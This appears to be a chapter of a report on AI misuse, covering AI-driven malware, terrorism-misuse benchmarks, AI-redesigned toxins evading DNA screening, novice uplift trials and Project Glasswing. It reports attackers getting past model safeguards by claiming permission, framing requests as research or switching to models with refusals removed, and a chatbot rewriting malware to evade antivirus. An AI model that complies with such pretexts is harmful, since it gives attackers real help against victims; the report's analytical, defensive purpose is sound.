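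One was CLOSEDQUORUM, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency. It has up to four models vote on its next step and needs no human operator. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) links its developer to posts about card fraud on criminal forums, but reports no confirmation that anyone used it on a victim. The version in circulation lacked working access keys, so Talos never saw the whole system run. Google had found another experimental program, PromptFlux, in June 2025. It prompted Google's closed model Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it.

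| Malware | Model | Where the model ran | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | GPT-4 (closed) | OpenAI's service | None |
| PromptFlux | Gemini (closed) | Google's service | Development or testing |
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder (open) | Hugging Face's service | Attacks on Ukrainian government bodies |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b (open) | A private copy | University research |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | Commercial services | None confirmed |

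Only PromptLock used a private copy of a model, and nobody used the malware in an attack. Malware that calls a model is a small part of the misuse. Criminals more often use a model to help them write code or messages, which may show no sign of the model.

Arctic Wolf found traces of DeepSeek's open model R1 in a collection of malware, including file names and citation marks from web searches. The company associates R1 mainly with novices, who liked its low price and ability in Chinese. Some of their programs did not run. The citation marks suggest that at least some of these people used an online chat service with web search, so they may not have downloaded the model.

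Better evidence comes from the logs that programming assistants keep of what their users ask. Talos collected many of these logs from machines that criminals had used. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, reports that safeguards gave little protection. Most attackers said that they had permission, and the model complied. When one attacker met resistance, he switched to an uncensored version of a model, which completed the task without question. Critics of open release worry about attackers having this option, although most of those in these logs did not need it.

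The logs also bear on the fear that AI will turn beginners into dangerous hackers. How much the models in these logs helped depended heavily on what the user already knew. Beginners produced working malware, but it was limited and they could not improve it much, while skilled attackers built sophisticated tools.

Several analysts have expected the change to be gradual. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported productivity gains but no breakthroughs by state hackers or propagandists. Andy Piazza, director of threat intelligence at Unit 42, said later that year that AI-assisted attacks did not yet require organisations to redesign their defences.

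Such judgements can quickly become outdated. By November, Google was reporting that states and criminals used teams of AI agents to speed up intrusions, and that one such system had turned software flaws into real attacks by itself (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). By then, investigators had also attributed attacks to the open model GLM-5.3.

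### Extremists and the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks how terrorists use technology, had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks by July 2026 in which people used AI for practical help. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Some of the attackers might have succeeded without AI, so these figures do not show that it caused the deaths. The published total also does not separate downloaded models from online services.

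In the same month the organisation published the first results of a test of how readily models help terrorists. It had listed 152 kinds of terrorist misuse and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open and four closed. The testers made each request in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher. They asked once, in text, and did not argue if the model refused. They graded nearly 2,500 answers. To measure uplift, they compared answers with what an automated web search could gather on the same subject.

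About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond the search. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. Describing a request as research raised the compliance rate from 17% to 42%, although the technical content stayed the same. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

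The safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi. An open model can therefore refuse as reliably as a closed one, as long as nobody alters it. The test also included two open models that other people had modified to remove the refusals, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

Tech Against Terrorism regards all its figures as minimums because real users can rephrase a request or keep asking. That is reasonable if the figures are taken to measure the models' willingness to help, but the graders judged only the texts, not whether anyone could carry out the instructions. Removing refusals can also make a model less competent, so an altered model that answers everything may answer some of it badly. The sample included only four closed models, so the averages are weak evidence of how open and closed models differ as groups.

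The organisation wants developers to try removing their own models' refusals before release and to publish the results. OpenAI has published such a test for gpt-oss, but hardly any other developer has done so. The organisation overlooked OpenAI's test and knew of none for any major open release.

The security scholars Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform what they do. Terrorists have usually chosen technology that is cheap, simple, accessible and easy to adapt, and many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because it considers an altered open model on a private computer to be almost exactly that kind of technology, and no company can observe or withdraw it. Tech Against Terrorism's argument is persuasive for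 small models. The largest open models need expensive hardware that few individuals own, although a criminal business could run one and sell access.

### Why known incidents are a poor measure

Most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from the companies that run closed models. For example, an Iranian hacking group asked Gemini for help with a program that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's operation and described the episode in its 2025 report. If the hackers had asked an open model on their own computer the same question, neither Google nor the model's developer would have had a record of it or an account to close.

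This difference distorts any comparison of how often criminals use closed and open models. Suppose they carry out 100 attacks with closed services and 500 with open models that they run privately. If companies detect and report 30% of the attacks through their services, and investigators trace only 2% of the others, the public record will contain 30 attacks with closed models and 10 with open ones, although criminals used open models five times as often.

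A lack of known attacks would not be strong evidence that a downloaded model is safe either, though it is good evidence for a well-monitored service. If each attack with a privately run model has a 2% chance of becoming known, there is a 36% chance that 50 such attacks all stay hidden (0.98^50). If monitoring raises the chance of discovery to 30%, that probability falls to less than one in ten million.

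But if the lack of cases is taken as proof that criminals are concealing them, no observation could refute that belief. Counts can also be too high, as PromptLock and Unit 42's collection of demonstrations show. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so even the record for closed services is incomplete.

Malware samples provide evidence that depends less on what a developer can see. A program that calls a model must contain its requests and some means of reaching the model. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a search tool that looks for these traces, including signs of software that runs models locally. But such traces are also common in harmless programs. When SentinelLABS searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for access keys to AI services, it found more than 7,000 files, almost all harmless. The method also misses malware that was written with a model's help but does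 not call one.

A computer seized from a suspect can contain the downloaded model and the owner's questions to it. This is the most direct evidence of private use, but it comes only from people who have been careless or already attracted attention. The logs that Talos collected are also limited because they came mainly from assistants that rely on online models.

Forum advertisements show what criminals want to buy, even when no AI company has noticed them. Google's analysts follow English- and Russian-language forums, where the trade in AI tools matured during 2025 and sellers of almost every notable product promised help with phishing. But sellers have reason to exaggerate, and a product's name does not show which model it uses. SentinelLABS found that many supposedly criminal chatbots, sold under names such as WormGPT, were ChatGPT with added instructions meant to get round its safeguards.

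Researchers could learn more from these sources by repeating the same count at regular intervals. If the share of malware samples that run a local model rose, or the share of seized computers that hold one, changes in what AI companies choose to report could not easily explain the increase. Unit 42's count of 12 cases among 405 samples could be the baseline, if later counts also record which model each program used and where it ran.

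## Biology: open design tools, untrained users and the screening of DNA orders

Unlike malware, which can do damage as soon as someone runs it, a toxin or virus designed on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it in a laboratory. That usually involves ordering DNA from a company, which can check the order before shipping it. In October 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that free AI tools could rewrite a known toxin so that these checks missed it. The checks were repaired quickly, but the researchers then spent well over a year deciding how much to tell the public.

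AI developers have worried more about chatbots, which might coach an untrained person through laboratory work. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested this by giving some beginners a chatbot and others only the internet.

### How suppliers check an order

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. DNA encodes the order of the amino acids, so a scientist who wants to produce a new protein usually starts by buying the DNA for it.

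Suppliers that screen DNA orders use software to compare each one with a database of known toxins and dangerous organisms and flag close matches for further review. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein. These suppliers also check whether the customer's institution is real and the stated purpose is plausible.

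This method detects only dangers that resemble known ones. *Beyond sequence similarity* notes that it also raises false alarms, since harmless DNA from a regulated organism can match the database. AI design tools can be used to exploit the first weakness. Given the shape of an existing protein, they can propose a different chain of amino acids that should fold into the same shape. Scientists use such tools to develop medicines and vaccines. Applied to a toxin, they may produce a version that works like the original but that the screening software does not recognise.

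### The test on 72 proteins

While preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether open tools could disguise a toxin in this way. They generated thousands of versions of ricin and asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run them through their screening software. The software missed them, according to a Microsoft Research podcast. Jacob Beal, whose team makes one of the screening programs, tried 10,000 altered versions of a toxin and told The Tech (*Preventing the next bioweapon*, 2025) that almost none were caught.

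The full study, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), appeared in Science. It covered 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. The researchers generated 76,080 variants with three open-source models, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), and submitted them to the makers of four screening programs.

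The researchers made none of the proteins. They used another AI tool to predict how each variant would fold, then scored it on how reliable the prediction seemed and how closely the predicted shape matched the original. They treated variants that scored well on both as the most likely to work, and so the most important for the screening software to catch.

Before the repair, the four programs' performance varied widely, and one missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, that after the repair the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work and missed the other 3%.

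The protection offered by a 97% detection rate depends on what suppliers do with flagged orders. Suppose a customer orders 20 variants and the software has a 97% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 46% (1 − 0.97^20), but the software will flag about 19 of the 20. A supplier that investigates will probably stop this customer, while one that only cancels the flagged items may ship any variant the software missed.

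The test demonstrated a weakness in the screening software, but it was a long way from demonstrating a usable weapon. It took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been poisonous. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Microsoft, investigated this question by making redesigned versions of harmless proteins in a laboratory. The results suggest that the tools may not be good enough to keep a protein working while changing it so much that the repaired software misses it.

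### Repairing the software

Beal found that his program failed because it looked for long stretches matching a known toxin, and the redesigned proteins had none. But the design tools had preserved the parts that the protein's structure depends on, so the program could look for those instead. Wittmann recalled that the major screening programs had a first repair within a week or two. The team then checked that the repairs worked on proteins other than ricin. In July 2024 it told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group for DNA screening, about the flaw and said where to get the updated software.

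The repair was quick because a few companies make the screening software and can update it like any other program. Telling defenders about a flaw before the public is standard practice in computer security, and Anthropic did this on a larger scale in Project Glasswing in 2026. But the design tools were already open when the researchers discovered the problem, so defenders had no lead time. Screening was vulnerable in the months before October 2023, though no one knew it, and anyone who had thought of the method could have used it.

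In July 2026 much of the same team published a harder test. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, examined whether the repaired programs would still recognise a redesigned protein if a customer ordered its DNA in short pieces. The researchers cut the DNA for 5,505 suspect proteins into about 700,000 pieces, some only 25 nucleotides (letters of DNA code) long, and added about 170,000 pieces from harmless proteins to measure false alarms.

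They scored each program with Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the program classified correctly. FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of dangerous sequences it missed. A perfect program scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. With equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a program that was right about 90% of each would score 0.8, and one that was right about 75% of each would score 0.5.

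Two of the four programs worked about as well on pieces of 50 nucleotides as on whole genes. The third missed many dangerous pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. At 50 nucleotides, scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a supplier's protection depends a lot on which program it uses.

The test was easier than it sounds because the researchers included only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four programs had already detected when whole. The results therefore provide little information about the variants that went undetected in the first study. Several of the researchers also work for companies that make or use the programs, although this gave the team access that outsiders would not have had.

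Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the repaired screening programs work against widely used design tools, but would fail against tools that could design working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones. Current tools mostly can't do this. If they could, screening would have to predict what a protein does without relying on its resemblance to natural proteins, and no program that does this is ready for use. Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the consortium, wants researchers to repeat the original study every six months, because the design tools it used were already two years old when it was published.

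### Deciding what to publish

The team drafted its first paper within a month, then spent 18 months to two years deciding what to include. At the 2023 workshop, a White House biosecurity official had advised against distributing the early results. Some experts told the team never to share such information, while others said nobody could build defences without it. The journal Science rejected the first submission because it left out too much for others to repeat the work.

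The researchers asked how much each piece of information would help a malicious person who already had the open design tools. This applied the marginal risk test to a scientific paper, and it allowed them to publish more than they had in their December 2024 preprint. They withheld the redesigned sequences, the record of which ones the software had caught, and the code that connected the tools.

Researchers can apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, for access to this material. IBBIS checks who they are and why they want it, and gives reasons if it refuses. Microsoft provided an endowment to keep the arrangement going. IBBIS comes close to the neutral body that critics proposed after GPT-2, although its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the study.

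The restrictions protect only the prepared data and code. The design tools are still public, so a skilled person could rebuild the method from them.

### Open models trained on biology

Developers can also try to limit what a biological model learns. Evo 2, an open model from the Arc Institute in California that can generate new DNA, was trained on DNA from all branches of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. This made the model poor at handling such viruses, but other researchers later restored some of this ability by fine-tuning it on the kind of data the developers had left out.

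Most developers of biological AI models do not appear to document any safeguards. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) cites a database of 1,196 such models compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguards, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. Many of the models may be harmless, so the figures do not measure how many are dangerous. About one in five was fine-tuned from an existing model, so a missing safeguard can pass from one model to the next.

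Closing the design tools might not solve the problem. Wittmann points out that nobody can tell by looking at a new protein whether it is dangerous, whereas a company can look at a picture and decide that its model should not have made it. He therefore favours protecting the whole process of making biological products over restricting individual models. But the method in his study began with a known toxin, so the operator of a closed service could compare the proteins its customers submit with a list of toxins, much as DNA suppliers do, and record who submitted them. Nobody can do this for a tool running on a private computer.

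Google DeepMind has developed a prototype, SynthID Bio, that hides a mark in AI-designed proteins without damaging their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. DNA suppliers could use the mark to recognise these designs. But a malicious person could avoid it by using an open tool that does not add one.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Design tools are of little use to someone who cannot do the laboratory work. The fear is that chatbots will teach them how to do it. Written tests, such as those OpenAI used on gpt-oss, can show only that a model can answer the questions correctly.

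The largest test with real laboratory work is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), from the research organisation Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests turned off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

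The participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Three of their five tasks stood in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small amounts of liquid and measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, so participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

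| Result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three main tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The models made no measurable difference to the main result, which was completing all three tasks. They seemed to help with growing cells, though for the full group the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models succeeded at this task about six days sooner. It also did slightly better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

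So few people finished the three main tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result for the main tasks is consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase.

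Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. The estimate still makes a very large average benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

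The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their plan before participants started work, which limited their freedom to choose a convenient result.

### Better scores on computers

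Beginners gained much more from AI when they only had to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* compared people with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks that required writing code or directing AI agents. People with access to the models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range roughly 2.6 to 6.9). The models often did better alone than the people using them, so the participants were not using the models' full abilities.

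Anthropic saw a similar pattern in 2025, when it asked small groups to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with its model Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. This was one of the results that led the company to release the model with extra safeguards.

These results are compatible with the Active Site trial. A beginner can copy a correct answer into a test without understanding it, but in the laboratory has to notice when cells look unhealthy or a sample is contaminated. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. The models also made mistakes that beginners could not catch. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often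 recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA.

Practical skill was sometimes less of an obstacle than experts expected. Over half of the participants without AI learned to grow human cells, which scientists usually learn from a teacher. Only a small share of those without AI, five people, completed all three main tasks in eight weeks, but a malicious group would not need every member to succeed.

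But the researchers made the work much easier than a real attempt would be. They provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the assembly of DNA, and let participants do the steps separately. Participants also didn't have to avoid attention or make a dangerous organism. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, who can judge a model's advice better and may gain more from it.

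### What a trial of closed models shows about open ones

All the models in the Active Site trial were closed, but their filters were turned off, so they gave the kind of help that anyone can get from an equally capable open model. People can therefore treat the results as a warning of what open models will offer once they catch up.

The warning has to come quickly to be useful. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later, in February 2026. If open models lag behind closed ones by as much in biology as in hacking, about four to seven months, comparable open models were arriving at about the time the results came out. The retrained version of gpt-oss nearly matched one of the tested models, OpenAI's o3, on written biology questions even before the trial ended.

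An open model that matches a closed one on written questions may still be worse at teaching people. For example, 60% of the participants with access to models uploaded pictures for them to examine, but gpt-oss handles only text. The trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but much weaker evidence about those of late 2026, and it may understate what later models can do, whether open or closed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst case, since models are improving, people are becoming better at using them, and new tools can automate some laboratory work.

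### Who screens, and what tests of suppliers found

If AI gives more people the knowledge to make something dangerous, checks on DNA orders become more important. In *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, the American think tank IFP argues that an order reveals both what someone wants to make and who they are. IFP also counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA orders.

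Suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since at least 2010. The consortium has more than 40 members in 10 countries, but that number doesn't show what share of all suppliers screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set a goal that over 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it will screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These goals suggest that both figures were lower in 2026.

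In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology managed to order all the genetic material needed to recreate the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, according to an article republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC). Of the 38 suppliers they approached, 36 shipped the order. A supplier may send such material to a customer it considers legitimate, so a delivery doesn't always mean that its screening software failed. But the result shows that good software is not enough if suppliers don't use it or don't act on what it finds, and the 97% detection rate in the Microsoft study is for the software alone.

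Screening DNA orders costs money, which puts a supplier at a disadvantage against competitors that do not screen and gives it a reason to skip the checks. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated screening system that could reduce this disadvantage. Its developers expect that, for many years, screening will keep most people from obtaining the material to start a pandemic, but that advances in protein design will gradually make it less effective.

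### The law in late 2026

The US government has long known about the danger. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) describe the measures that followed as "reactive steps". For years the government only recommended screening. A 2024 framework tied screening to federal research money, but the government began rewriting the framework in 2025.

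The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline set by a presidential order. Scientists with federal funding for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, using a system that NIST has verified.
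- They must check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new federal money for up to five years.

NIST will also test suppliers and screening systems by posing as an attacker, so the government will no longer have to rely on suppliers' own claims about how well they screen. The software took weeks to repair after Horvitz and Wittmann found the flaw, but requiring even publicly funded laboratories to buy from suppliers that use such software will have taken four years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

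The policy's main gap is that it does not cover privately funded companies, laboratories and individuals. Suppliers that serve both publicly and privately funded customers may screen everyone, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the policy a worthwhile start but warned that someone could still split an order for a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of an article in Science. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for machines apply only to new ones, and that people can alter organisms without buying long stretches of synthetic DNA. NIST's work also depends on funding that it may not receive.

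Congress could close the largest gap by requiring every supplier to screen DNA orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have introduced a bill that would require this of all companies selling to American customers, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Major American suppliers support legislation for the whole market. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter reported by GEN. In November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine the competing bills and pass them.

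Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to influence other countries even without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will have to meet them to keep their American customers. Suppliers without American customers would not have this incentive to screen.

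Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but is only one of many defences. She wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, both of which would also help in a natural epidemic. Unlike screening, these measures do not depend on recognising a dangerous order before it ships.

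## Project Glasswing in 2026: a head start for defenders

Microsoft's researchers told the makers of DNA screening software about its flaw before they told the public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic attempted something similar for a large part of the world's software. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking, and kept it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before anyone else had a comparable one.

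### Why Anthropic withheld the model

To break into a computer, an attacker usually has to find a vulnerability (a flaw in the software) and then write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw). Few people can do this against well-tested software, so flaws sometimes survive for decades. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview did both with almost no human help. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers of all three had repaired these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

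Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and feared that some would release them without protection. In May it wrote that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse of such a model. General release in April would have given the model to attackers and defenders on the same day. The programmer Simon Willison agreed at once with the decision to restrict access, in his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

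The first participants included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. Participants used the model through Anthropic's or a cloud company's service, so they never held its weights.

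### What participants found and how much they repaired

In its May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

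Anthropic published few details. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix comes out, so that users have time to update. This secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the figure of 10,000.

A second search is easier to follow. Anthropic used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects and keeps a public dashboard of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the counts for May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November. The May figure for suspected flaws comes from the company's update.

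| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The numbers shrink at every stage because people have to do the work. For most of the serious findings, an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, judges how bad it is and writes a report. By May these firms and Anthropic had examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious. They confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as real and serious. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to write and test a fix, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

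Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. At the time of that report, maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The average presumably covers only those 75, so it would leave out flaws that were taking longer to repair.

Companies that own their code can fix it faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security service used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as the open-source effort had recorded fixing by November, so a lack of people who can change the code seems to limit repairs more than a lack of powerful models.

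Some of the figures are also in doubt. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed public ledger. The dashboard then showed 421 repairs, but the ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat the comparison. The count of repairs could also be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

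The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. By November, the share of flaws that had been patched had doubled to about one in eight.

### Whether Mythos Preview was a real advance

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Other sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several hacking tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no disaster. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about finding flaws than about exploiting them.

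The evidence on exploits was clear. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The two models had looked alike partly because some testers used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

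The model's ability to find flaws was harder to assess because the available tests had become too easy. At 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous search in those months, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. When the model examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves reviewers' time.

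Schneier may therefore be right about finding flaws, but Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting them. Attackers and defenders outside the project could already search for flaws with models on general sale, so restricting Mythos Preview mainly kept the ability to write exploits scarce. Attackers need that ability more than defenders do, although defenders also benefit from it because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

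### Measuring how far behind open models were

The head start could last only until an open model matched Mythos Preview. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two leading open models (DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June) with earlier closed ones to estimate how long open models usually take to catch up. It published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

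The first of the institute's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as breaking into websites, breaking codes and working out what a program does without its source code. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest required more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

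The second was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for it. The models worked alone, usually for ten runs each, and the institute recorded how far they got.

| Open model | Test | Closest earlier closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
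| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

The institute based its overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. In unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

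The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Claude run, although each run would probably not get as far. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but the institute ran the open models through other companies, so real costs may differ. Safeguards hardly interfered, as DeepSeek only sometimes refused a task and the testers then asked again.

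The institute made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It gave the network attack less weight than the short tasks because it has few such simulations and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks also had no defenders watching them.

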